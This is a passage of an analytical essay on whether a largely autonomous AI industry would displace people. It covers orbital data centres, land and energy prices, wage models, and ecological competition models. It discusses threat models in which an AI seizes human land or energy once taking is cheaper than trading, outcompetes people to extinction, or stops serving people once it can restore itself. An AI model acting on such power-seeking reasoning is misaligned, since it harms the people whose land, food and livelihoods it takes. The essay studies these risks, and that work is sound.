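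His figure for the area of land is plausible. Land north of 60° and wet tropical forest each make up roughly a tenth of ice-free land, and monsoon belts and cloudy coasts could supply the rest. But well under one per cent of people live north of 60°, because much of this refuge is hard to live in. The table also shows that land described as "poor for panels" can still produce useful solar power. The central Amazon gets about as much sun as Bardi assumes for his best sites, though heat and damp wear panels out faster there. Germany gets less than half as much sun as the Atacama but still makes more than a tenth of its electricity from solar panels.

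Bare desert, sand and rock cover only about another fifth of ice-free land. The remaining two-fifths or so, including the Mediterranean, the American plains and much of the African savanna, suits both panels and people. Bardi's final division of the planet also fits poorly with his own map. He gives AI a presence near the equator, where he had just said that cloud makes panels inefficient. He gives people the temperate and polar regions, although about two in five people now live in the tropics.

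### What usually happens between species

A broader argument for coexistence draws on how other species treat each other. Species with very different abilities often cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and catch more rodents near the monkeys. Other species avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do, and a great many ignore each other, as people and plankton do. Eradication is rare by comparison. On this argument, greater ability does not change the odds, because an AI that could easily wipe people out could also easily avoid them or trade with them. Even a power-seeking AI with goals opposed to ours would therefore probably cooperate with people, keep its distance or ignore them.

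How often one species displaces another depends on which pairs one counts. Most pairs have never met, or have no limiting resource in common. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 pairs are like this and all of them persist, while in 15 of the remaining 20 one species displaces the other. Displacement then happens in 1.5 per cent of all pairs, but in 75 per cent of those that meet and share a limiting resource. Applying the lower figure to people and AI assumes that they belong with the 980, which is the point in dispute. A count of living species also leaves out those that have died out. Bardi notes that at least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago, and ours is the only one left.

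The claim about ability is half right. If an AI only wanted to be rid of a nuisance, the greater ease of avoiding people might well offset the greater ease of killing them. If it wanted the land that people were using, avoiding them would mean giving up that land, however capable the AI became. Our own record is discouraging, because people took more land as they became more capable, and they and their livestock now make up about 96 per cent of the total mass of mammals. Most wild mammal species still exist, and so coexist with us by a count of species, but many have lost most of their numbers.

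People did much of that damage through indifference. Bardi says our relatives the chimpanzees and bonobos survived because people don't want to live in trees, but both are now endangered, partly because people clear their forests for farms and timber. Counting them as cases of indifference, along with plankton, doesn't separate harmless neglect from lethal neglect. The argument does show that ability alone doesn't predict eradication, and it raises the question of whether it would be cheaper for an AI industry to go around people than to clear them away. Some prices are now available for the case of orbit.

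### Orbital computing in late 2026

Very little computing has been done in space so far. On 2 November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. According to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race*, the company used the chip a month later to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. In January 2026 Axiom Space launched what the Atlantic Council describes as the company's first dedicated orbital data-centre nodes.

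The plans are much larger. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio in the United States, authorised Elon Musk's company SpaceX to put Starmind, a network of up to a million data-centre satellites, into orbit. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that nine companies have such plans. The licence requires one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040. Low orbit is also already in use. Astronomers objected to the effect on telescopes, and GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for dead satellites in only the two of six altitude bands that are below 600 kilometres.

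Each satellite of the first model, AI1, would supply its chips with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, from solar panels spanning 70 metres (Notebookcheck, *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space*). Notebookcheck also expects prototypes to fly in early 2027. By October 2026 the planned panels had grown to more than 250 kilowatts (Jin, 2026, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*). Nvidia has announced a computer built for the Starmind satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*), and Google has booked a Blue Origin rocket for its own project, Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*).

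Whether any of this is profitable depends heavily on launch prices. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* quotes SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per tonne for AI1, so a megawatt of orbital computing would weigh about 14.3 tonnes (1,000/70). The two lower prices in the table come from Canales (2026), in *Starmind*.

| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| $4,000 (roughly the list price of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket) | $57 million |
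| $500 (cited by Starcloud's chief executive in March) | $7.1 million |
| $30 (Starcloud's figure) | $0.43 million |

An AI data centre on the ground costs very roughly $50 million per megawatt, most of it for chips. Launch would therefore double that cost at Falcon 9 prices but add little at $30 a kilogram. SpaceX needs Starship, its reusable rocket, to get anywhere near the lower prices. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, when it released 26 communications satellites (Hill 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*), and it has reached orbit once more since then.

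SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches annually. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. At 100 tonnes per launch and 70 kilowatts per tonne, those would add about 1 gigawatt a year, comparable to one very large data-centre campus on the ground.

Canales expects a pilot fleet at most, and cites four independent cost models in which computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 times to over three times as much as equivalent computing on the ground. He used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the licence. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* is more optimistic, estimating that orbital data centres could match the cost of present-day ones on the ground within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, though they probably won't hold a meaningful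 share of computing before 2030. Because nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit, orbital data centres may need about 38 per cent more solar panels, racks and cooling equipment over five years. These estimates assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first, so they apply to the present-day AI industry, not a largely autonomous one.

Companies are looking to orbit partly for cheap sunlight and partly because people on the ground can refuse them land and electricity. In parts of Britain and North America a new data centre can wait five to 15 years for power, according to Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026), and local opposition slows projects further. SpaceX advertises an escape from zoning fights on its website. An AI industry that could override such refusals would lose this reason to leave, so the current interest in orbit is weak evidence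 for Bardi's later migration.

### Shedding heat in a vacuum

People often assume that cooling is easy in space because space is cold. But a vacuum insulates, as it does in a thermos flask, and with no air or water to carry heat away a satellite can only radiate it. Radiation per square metre rises with the fourth power of temperature. For a flat panel radiating from both faces at 300 kelvin (27°C), with an emissivity of 0.9, meaning that it gives off 90 per cent as much as a perfect radiator:

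2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ = 827 watts per square metre

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves as heat, so at 827 watts per square metre, one megawatt of computing needs about 1,200 square metres of radiator. The true area would be somewhat larger because the radiator also absorbs heat from Earth. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the light at 1,360 watts per square metre would need about 2,900 square metres to supply that megawatt, more than twice the radiator's area.

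Running hotter shrinks it. AI1 has 110 square metres of radiator for a peak of 150 kilowatts, which comes to 1,364 watts per square metre. If both faces radiate, the temperature has to be:

(1,364 / (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸))^¼ = 340 kelvin

That is 67°C, which is warm for a coolant but cooler than many chips run. If SpaceX used the full 250 kilowatts of the October design for computing, the radiator would have to grow to about 183 square metres or run even hotter.

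Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, see orbit mainly as a place to keep computing's heat away from the biosphere, which would require radiators covering several square kilometres. They add that a satellite must run long enough to make up for the heat of its own launch. For satellites launched on Starship, that would take about three months. The rocket burns about 1,100 tonnes of methane, which releases some 5.5 × 10¹³ joules, and a hundred tonnes of satellites at 70 kilowatts per tonne would give off 7 megawatts in orbit. Bardi calls cooling a problem for careful engineering and sees no upper bound on the heat that space could absorb, and the arithmetic supports him. Radiators add weight and cost, but they don't rule out moving computing to orbit.

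### Why a better site might not empty the old one

Even if orbit is the better site, AI industry would start on Earth, where its factories, power lines and mines already are. Bardi acknowledges that geological processes have also concentrated Earth's metals into ores, and he expects AI to mine whatever people have left. He thinks it would otherwise leave the surface alone because it would put its limited resources where they are most productive.

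This reasoning holds only if launch is cheap enough relative to building machinery. Suppose that a tonne of machinery earns 5 units a year in orbit and 1 on the ground, and that launching a tonne costs as much as building nine more. The same money then buys either one tonne in orbit, earning 5, or ten tonnes on the ground, earning 10, so the ground is the better investment even though it gets a fifth of the sunlight. If launching a tonne costs only as much as building one more, the same money earns 5 in orbit or 2 on the ground. New investment should then go to orbit, as Bardi expects, as long as both sites draw on the same budget.

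Industry in space and industry on Earth might not keep sharing a supply of machines. Once industry in space can build itself from lunar or asteroid material, it no longer needs machines from Earth. The machines still on Earth can't easily follow, because the deep gravity well that makes Earth a poor source of metal for space also makes it hard to leave. They would do best to keep expanding wherever an extra solar panel returned more than it took to build, however much better panels did in space. Oil companies similarly keep pumping their fields on land when they drill offshore, because a site stays valuable to an expanding industry as long as it is profitable, even if a richer one exists.

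Bardi thinks that trees stop at the treeline because cold hampers the movement of nutrients between roots and leaves, while many plant ecologists think that cold stops trees from forming new tissue. On either account, trees would die out above the line even without competition from grass. In Tilman's formula, r (the fastest rate of growth) has fallen below m (the rate of loss), so no amount of light would sustain them. Solar panels in northern Europe, by contrast, repay the energy used to make them in about a year and a half and last 25 years or more, so their number could still grow there, though more slowly. AI industry could therefore operate on both sides of the line Bardi draws, while people could not follow it into orbit in large numbers.

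### When the line would hold

Something other than geography would then have to stop AI industry at the border. People might enforce a boundary by law or by force, if they still could, or the AI might prefer to leave them room. With a good alternative site, the AI would give up less by acting on that preference, so even a weak one might be enough, much as in Greenblatt's argument about how much an AI would give up by sparing people. Bardi ends with an appeal to mercy, which he thinks comes naturally to superior minds, but his argument about the treeline doesn't support that claim about motives.

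For separate settlement to protect people, expansion into space would also have to become cheaper than further growth on Earth before that growth took much of the land that feeds them. World grain stocks cover only about four months' use, so a contest for land lasting ten or twenty years, which Bardi can reasonably call transient, could still kill most people if it cut harvests deeply for two of those years.

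Industry in space would also need its own mines and factories. Musk has said that launching 100 gigawatts of AI satellites a year would first require 100 gigawatts a year of chip production on Earth, according to SatNews (2026). Until factories off Earth take over that production, orbital computing reduces the demand for electricity and sites on the ground but adds to the demand for Earth's materials.

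The division would hold only if every AI system able to use Earth respected it. A short forum post, *What Does an ASI Political Ecology Mean for Human Survival?*, suggests that superintelligence may take the form of many specialised agents, because signals cross the solar system too slowly for one system to run everything. It raises the possibility that people could live among them like the many species in Hutchinson's paradox of the plankton. Such variety could help people in other ways, but it makes a division by place harder to sustain. An AI specialised for work on Earth would have little reason to leave, and it would have more room if the others left.

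Finally, the industry in space would have to let sunlight reach Earth. A million satellites 70 metres by 20 would block at most about one part in 100,000 of it. But SpaceX's application called the network the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to a notice from the FCC (2026). Such a civilization uses the full power of its star, and a swarm on that scale could darken Earth unless its builders deliberately left a gap.

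## The view that humans would be outbid rather than attacked

Several economists expect a large AI industry to get its land and electricity by paying more for them than people can. A farmer might lease a wheat field to a solar company because the lease pays better than wheat. If enough farmers did the same, bread would cost more, and people whose incomes didn't keep up would go without, even though nobody had attacked them or broken a law. Ecologists would call this exploitation competition, with rising prices having the same effect as the shrinking supply of bacteria in Gause's tubes.

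### Why a better worker might still hire a worse one

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less other output to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. The economist Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he published on Noahpinion in 2024 and republished with a clarification in 2026. Suppose an AI can use a gigaflop of computing power to conduct a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment wastes $1,000. The human doctor should therefore see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

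Readers often reply that computing power will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a world with more AI is also richer, so the best uses of AI keep gaining value and there is always a better use for it than the least productive jobs.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the extreme case in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without end. A worker's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. In Smith's example, an AI needs a fifth of a gigaflop to match an hour of the human doctor's work. While a gigaflop earns $2,000 in engineering, replacing the doctor for that hour costs $400, more than the $200 the hour is worth. If chips became so plentiful that another gigaflop earned only $50, replacing the doctor would cost $10, and no clinic would pay a human doctor more than that for the hour.

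In the basic version of Restrepo's model, the value of computing power and wages both level off above zero. If AI also does scientific research, wages can keep rising, but the economy grows faster, so labour's share of income tends to zero. The world is a long way from that limit. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On those figures, eight billion people had at least several thousand times the capacity of the machines, though the estimate for computers dates from 2023 and is now too low.

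Smith argues that comparative advantage protects human incomes only if something limits AI that does not also limit people. He thinks most readers missed this condition, and in 2026 he put it at the top of the article. Computing power is such a limit because brains don't run on chips, but energy and land limit people too. If anyone could turn more energy directly into more AI, it might be profitable to let people starve and use their energy for computing. Smith now favours some legal limit on data centres for this reason.

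He doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, because the cost of a new chip factory roughly doubles every four years while energy prices have changed little. But the price of a factory is a poor guide to the price of computing, which has fallen enormously over the same decades because each generation of chips can do far more computation. Chips do limit AI today, but it is much less clear whether they still would in a largely autonomous industry that built its own factories.

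### What happened to the horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too, but their number in the United States had fallen 85 per cent by 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. In Smith's account, the scarce resources were city land for stables and the human time that horses needed, and people had more profitable uses for both once motor vehicles arrived. Food had not run short, since the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

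The essay on horse employment uses invented figures to show why comparative advantage didn't help horses. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. On a farm with three acres to plough, having the horse plough one lets the tractor haul another ten ton-miles. But if that freight earns less than a day's upkeep for the horse, the farmer does better without the horse, despite its comparative advantage.

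*What about the horses* adds that engines were better at nearly everything horses did. Engines made transport cheap, but a horse could pull no more than before, so a day of its work was worth less.

Very little of the decline required killing. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered about 6 per cent. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines and presumably bred fewer replacements. In Tilman's model, such a population's growth has dropped below its losses, even though its food is plentiful.

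Unlike horses, people can learn to use new machines and can own them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* relies on both differences, and predicts that the owners of AI will spend some of their gains on things people make. It concedes that even guaranteed work may not pay enough to buy food.

### Going hungry in a rich economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways people could lose economic power without a sudden takeover. In relative disempowerment, the milder form, people remain prosperous but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and the rising prices of these resources make necessities unaffordable. If AI can also use the resources more productively, there is constant pressure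 to move them away from human uses. Suppliers may stop producing what people need once people account for little of the spending. Entertainment and some medicines might still be almost free.

Smith compares this to two historical cases in which distant buyers with more money drew resources away from local people. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late nineteenth century, growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

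The passage in *Gradual Disempowerment* has no model behind it, but Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, supplies one. He considers AI that can replace people in all work, and writes total output as:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, whether human or AI, K is machines and buildings, W is land and A is the level of technology. Suppose labour and machines both grow n-fold while land stays fixed. Output grows by a factor of n^(a+b), or n^(1−c), but it must cover wages for n times as many workers, so the wage changes by a factor of n^(−c).

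The size of c, land's share of output, therefore matters a great deal. In February 2025 the economist Philip Trammell agreed that scarce natural resources could lower wages under full automation, but he noted that they now take only a small share of output, so the effect looks weak unless conditions change a lot. If c is 0.05, a thousandfold expansion lowers the wage by 29 per cent, and a 41 per cent improvement in technology would offset that.

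That is the fall in what the wage can buy of an average product. Some goods need much more land than others. On the same assumptions, what a wage can buy of a good in which land makes up a share s of the cost changes by n^(−s). For a thousandfold expansion with no change in technology, and with an assumed share of 0.3 for food:

| What the worker buys | Land's share of its cost | Amount the wage buys, compared with before |
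|---|---|---|
| Average product | 0.05 | 71 per cent |
| Food | 0.3 | 13 per cent |
| Use of land itself | 1 | 0.1 per cent |

So the wage can hold up fairly well by the usual measure and still buy only an eighth as much food. Farming would have to become about eight times as productive to make up for this. General progress in technology raises wages and rents together in this model, so it doesn't help a worker rent land. The formula also assumes that land's share of income stays the same however scarce land becomes. If other inputs are hard to substitute for land, its share would rise and workers would do worse than the table suggests.

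Barnett's explanation of why nothing stops the fall in wages is close to Tilman's R* rule. In an economy with only human workers, a wage below subsistence shrinks the population, and scarcer labour pushes the wage back up. AI workers that cost less to run than a person costs to feed would keep multiplying after the wage fell below human subsistence, until it covered only their own upkeep. The wage corresponds to the nutrient in Tilman's rule, and AI has the lower R* because it can persist on a lower wage. Barnett guesses a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

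Past automation gives little warning that humans could be outbid. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share of income going to labour accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, and that further automation should raise wages in all twelve of the rich countries they examined. But machines in those decades still needed people to work alongside them. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages may rise while automation leaves enough for people to do, then collapse if it becomes complete, and that scarce inputs that can't be reproduced may deepen the fall. In a lecture published as *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek points out that land was the main bottleneck for most of history. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input, and AI could end labour's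 scarcity.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose, because if they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as before and earn their old wages. He adds that this argument fails if production needs some other scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Even then, he finds, the combined total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would rise. In the thousandfold expansion above, suppose output starts at 100, of which human workers receive 60 and landowners 5. At the end, the same workers receive about 42 and the landowners about 3,500. If people owned the land, people as a whole would be far richer, but those who lived on wages alone could still go hungry.

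### Why automation need not raise the price of land

The expectation that land will become dearer is itself open to challenge. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks what happens to the price of something in fixed supply as automation makes other goods cheap. In his model people divide their resources among an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a basic resource that they can either consume directly or use to make the automated good. The income that owners earn because the supply of what they own cannot grow is scarcity rent, and its total is:

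pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Here p is the price of the fixed good and S is the amount of it. M is the total supply of the basic resource, q is the amount of it needed to make one unit of the automated good, and X is the number of units made. Production uses qX of the resource, and people consume the remaining M − qX directly. They always spend on the fixed good and the basic resource in the ratio β to γ, where β and γ measure how strongly they want each. Adding up everyone's spending gives the formula.

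Cheaper automated goods raise the rent only if people end up spending less on them in total. If robots halve the cost of a journey and people travel three times as far, spending on travel, qX, rises by half and less is left to spend on land. Whether spending rises or falls depends on how quickly an extra unit of the automated good loses value as people consume more. Song measures this by the curvature of their preferences, ρ = −xv″(x)/v′(x), where v′(x) is the value of one more unit to someone who already has x. When ρ is constant at 1.8, doubling what a person has cuts the value of the next unit to less than a third of what it was, compared with about two-thirds when ρ is 0.6.

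Song solved the model for three values of ρ. The starting and final prices below come from solving it again with a 100,000-fold rise in productivity, which reproduces his price changes exactly. Each person has 10 units of the basic resource, and β and γ are equal.

| Curvature ρ | Price of the fixed good at the start | Price at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.77 | 0.05 | −3.716 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
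| 1.8 | 2.78 | 9.91 | +7.131 |

These results come from an invented economy, so they can't be used to predict how far any real price will move. But they show that automation doesn't necessarily raise the price of land. If people want ever more of the automated good, land can become almost worthless.

However, the machines in the model take up no land, so it leaves out the competition that most worries Barnett and Smith. The only bidders are people who want the land for themselves. If machines occupied half the land and people spent the same amount on the other half, the price per hectare would double. Song's result therefore counts against the claim that richer people must bid up land, but not against the claim that a growing AI industry would. The industry's effect on land prices depends on how much land and energy it needs, and on what a hectare earns from solar panels compared with crops.

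Song also tests whether scarce computing power stays valuable, which matters for Smith's hope that chips will hold AI back. With a fixed stock of chips that do ever more work for a fixed demand, the total rent on them falls from 64 to almost nothing. With a hard limit on what the chips can produce, the rent rises from 446 to 607. So Smith's argument needs the work that chips can do to stay scarce, as well as the number of chips.

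### The same rent for two people

Suppose Ana and Ben each earn $20,000 a year. Each needs one plot of land for food and shelter, and $8,000 for everything else. Ana owns no land and rents her plot. Ben owns two plots, lives on one and rents out the other. An AI company then starts leasing land nearby, and the rent for a plot rises from $4,000 to $24,000 a year.

| | Left over for Ana | Left over for Ben |
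|---|---|---|
| Rent of $4,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| Rent of $24,000 | −$12,000 | $36,000 |
| Rent of $24,000, with half of all land rent taxed and shared equally | $0 | $24,000 |
| Rent of $24,000, with one plot owned by each | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Rent of $24,000, with no wages, tax or sharing | −$32,000 | $16,000 |

The rise costs Ana $20,000 a year and brings Ben the same amount, although they do the same work for the same pay. She has to leave, and the company can take her plot without knowing she exists. If both then lose their jobs, Ben is as well off as he was at the start. A tax on half the rent is just enough to let Ana stay, and Ben still has more than before the company came.

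How the government pays Ana also matters. If it gave her a fixed $12,000 a year and the rent doubled to $48,000, she would be $24,000 short. With a half share of the tax, she would be $12,000 short, because her payment would have doubled too. With her own plot, she would still have $12,000 left, however high the rent went.

Income from property could support people whose wages fall, much as the algae inside *Paramecium bursaria* feed their host when a rival has taken most of the bacteria. Barnett similarly says he is predicting low wages, not starvation, since people may also live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

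In Song's model, once spending on automated goods has settled, each person's share of the fixed good is a weighted average of their share of purchasing power, counted before land rent, and their share of land ownership. If the weights are equal, Ana and Ben have equal purchasing power, and Ben owns all the land, Ana gets to use a quarter of it and Ben three-quarters. Song assumes people can always make do with a little less, so his model can show Ana squeezed onto a smaller plot but not left with too little land to survive.

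Dividing land equally doesn't always make access more equal. In a simulation with 200 people, it halved inequality in access when those with the most money also owned the most land. When the landowners were those with the least money, their land had exactly made up for their lack of money, so dividing the land created inequality where there had been none. Song also finds that moving money to poorer people doesn't necessarily lower the price of land, because the effect depends on how much of that money they spend on land.

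Few people are in Ben's position with respect to AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports Gini coefficients for the United States, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Ownership of startups is even more concentrated. If income moves from wages to property, most people will therefore start with very little of the property that earns it.

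Growiec and colleagues expect computers and robots to be the lasting bottleneck. They favour giving everyone a share of such capital, or paying a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it. If land or energy proves to be the bottleneck, as Barnett expects in the long run, much of the income would go to the owners of land or energy, and a tax that missed them would leave Ana's problem unsolved. Growiec and colleagues also note that profits kept by autonomous AI have the same effect on inequality within a country as profits going to foreigners, since residents receive neither.

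Trammell thinks full automation might lead to much more redistribution, because heavy taxes would no longer discourage people from doing work that the economy needs. Smith expects most governments to tax AI owners or restrict AI's use of energy before letting people starve. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, since a state funded by taxes from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Redistribution could be affordable in economic terms, but it is much harder to know whether anyone would be able to insist on it.

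### When taking is cheaper than trading

Ben's rent depends on the company respecting his title to the land. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong explains why an AI might not respect it. Suppose a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it to the AI for two hamburgers, both use half the energy they would have needed without the trade. The person spends 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI spends 10 instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the person's 10,000 joules, so it could gain more by taking the energy than by trading.

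Suppose the person makes 100 videos a day. Armstrong says that an AI with only one day to consider would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure leaves out the trade the AI would lose by trying. A day's trade saves it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while a successful seizure would bring it 50,000 videos. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is better than about one in a thousand. That threshold is still very low, and the way to raise it is to make failure worse for the AI. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have some other protection, but doesn't supply that protection.

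Yudkowsky makes the same objection in MIRI's essay on sunlight. Two countries can each gain by trading hot dogs for buns, even if one is better at making both. But Europeans who reached the Americas often gained more by taking land than they could have by trading with its inhabitants. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could make something from Earth's sunlight that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light itself.

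Countries today mostly trade with weaker neighbours rather than seize their land. Armstrong gives several reasons, including that much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which war damages, and that governments have to persuade their own citizens to fight. An AI that could replace the workers and rebuild the factories would lose little of that value by invading. Today, courts and police make it worse for AI companies to seize land than to pay for it, and the companies lease their sites. If that protection weakened, rising land prices would endanger Ben as well as benefit him, because the more rent he collected, the more someone could gain by ignoring his title.

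## The view that AI systems need people and compete mainly with one another

Ben's title to his land would be safer if the company leasing it needed people like him. In 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler similarly supposed that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. In the modern version of this view, human attention, approval and upkeep are resources that AI systems need. The supply of users, buyers and engineers is limited, so each system competes mainly with other AI systems rather than with people.

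This view describes today's AI industry fairly well. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to act for owners who control the agents' energy, maintenance and retirement. Agents built to pursue their own survival would compete with people as a separate population, but Yang and Zhai expect few of them because they would be risky and of little use to buyers. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) adds that AI systems depend on people for training data. In its equations, more mutual help raises the equilibrium level of every population. This result follows almost directly from assuming mutual help, so it isn't evidence about whether the help would last.

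### Limiting oneself more than the other

Ecologists have a precise version of the idea that rivalry within a population can protect its neighbours. Let N₁ be the number of people and N₂ the number of AI systems, in whatever units are convenient. The standard model of two competitors gives their growth per head as:

people: r₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

AI: r₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

Here α₁₂ measures how much each AI system slows the growth of the human population, and α₂₂ measures how much it slows the growth of the AI population. Likewise, α₂₁ and α₁₁ measure how much each person slows the growth of the AI and human populations, respectively. Coexistence is stable when each population limits itself more than it limits the other, which means that α₁₂ is less than α₂₂ and α₂₁ is less than α₁₁.

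Adler, Smull and colleagues, in *Competition and coexistence in plant communities*, found 39 studies that had measured land plants' effects on both their own species and another. In about two-thirds of the pairs, plants hindered both species, and on average they hindered their own four to five times as strongly. In nearly all the remaining pairs, they hindered their own species and helped the other, which is closer to what optimists expect of AI. But *Competitive ability underpins the effect of spatial aggregation on plant performance* found that competition between species was sometimes about as strong as competition within them, and *Predator interference and complexity–stability in food webs* cites a community of plant-eating insects in which about half the species faced stronger competition from other species than from their own. Field studies, like counts of living species, also miss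 most pairs in which one species has already excluded the other.

People can also die out even if each extra person slows people's growth more than each extra AI system does. Adler and colleagues give an example with α₁₁ = 0.1, α₂₁ = 0.08, α₂₂ = 0.01 and α₁₂ = 0.02. If population 1 is people and population 2 is AI, each extra person slows people's growth five times as much as each extra AI system does. But AI barely limits itself, so it grows to 1/0.01 = 100 units. People's growth is then r₁(1 − 0.02 × 100) = −r₁, and they die out. The relevant comparison is between each AI system's effects on people and on AI, and here it slows people's growth twice as much as AI's.

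Now suppose that AI systems need human users, and that each new system leaves fewer users for the others, which raises α₂₂ to 0.04. AI alone would stop growing at 25 units, a level at which a small human population could still grow. The two populations settle at 8.3 units each, compared with 10 for people living alone. If AI later stops needing users and α₂₂ falls back to 0.01, people disappear.

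Rivalry among AI systems protects people only if it limits the total amount of AI. Two AI companies can compete fiercely over whose data centres get built and still build more of them than either would have built alone.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether competition among AI systems would favour the helpful ones. The competitors are lineages, families of AI systems descended from shared weights or training methods. In each training and deployment cycle of three months to a year, every copy in a lineage either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or puts everything it earns into making more copies. Lo and Zhao call the first behaviour "aligned", whatever the system's internal goals are.

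Because the copies share weights, data and hardware, one fault can strike them all. People then restore some copies and try to favour those that served them, and a lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself. The average number of copies that each copy carries into the next cycle is:

| | Normal cycle | Cycle with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that serves people | m(1 − c) | s·h_H + h_A |
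| Copy that only replicates | m | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A |

In a normal cycle, m is the number of new copies a copy has the resources to make, and c is the fraction it gives up by serving people. After a failure, human restoration provides h_H and the lineage provides h_A for itself. The accuracy of human targeting, s, is the chance that people restore a copy that served them. They restore one that didn't with probability 1 − s.

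In normal cycles, a lineage that serves people only loses by it. Its service might make people richer and better able to maintain AI, but this benefits every lineage, including those that did nothing. So if people restore copies at random (s = ½), the lineages that do nothing outcompete those that serve people.

With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the result is different. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in any cycle, and f the share of a lineage's copies that serve people. The lineage's long-run growth rate is:

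p log(f·h_H) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc))

This is highest when:

p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc)

f = p/c

If failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles and serving people takes up 10 per cent of a copy's output, the lineage that eventually outnumbers the rest has 20 per cent of its copies serving people. A lineage with no copies serving people grows faster until its first failure, when nobody restores it. If every copy serves people, the lineage always recovers but makes 10 per cent fewer copies in each normal cycle.

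When targeting is imperfect, or a lineage can restore itself, the best share is lower:

f = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − s) + h_A/h_H]/(2s − 1)

If the formula gives a negative number, no copies serve people. With the same 2 and 10 per cent, the shares are:

| Accuracy of human targeting | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 5% of human capacity | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
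| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are two thresholds here. Even if a lineage depends completely on people for repair, people must target their help with an accuracy above:

((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p) = 0.118/0.138 = 0.855

And even if people never make a mistake, the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of theirs, must stay below:

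p/((1 − p)c) = 0.02/0.098 = 0.204

AI therefore doesn't have to match human engineers before it loses this incentive to help people. A fifth of their capacity is enough.

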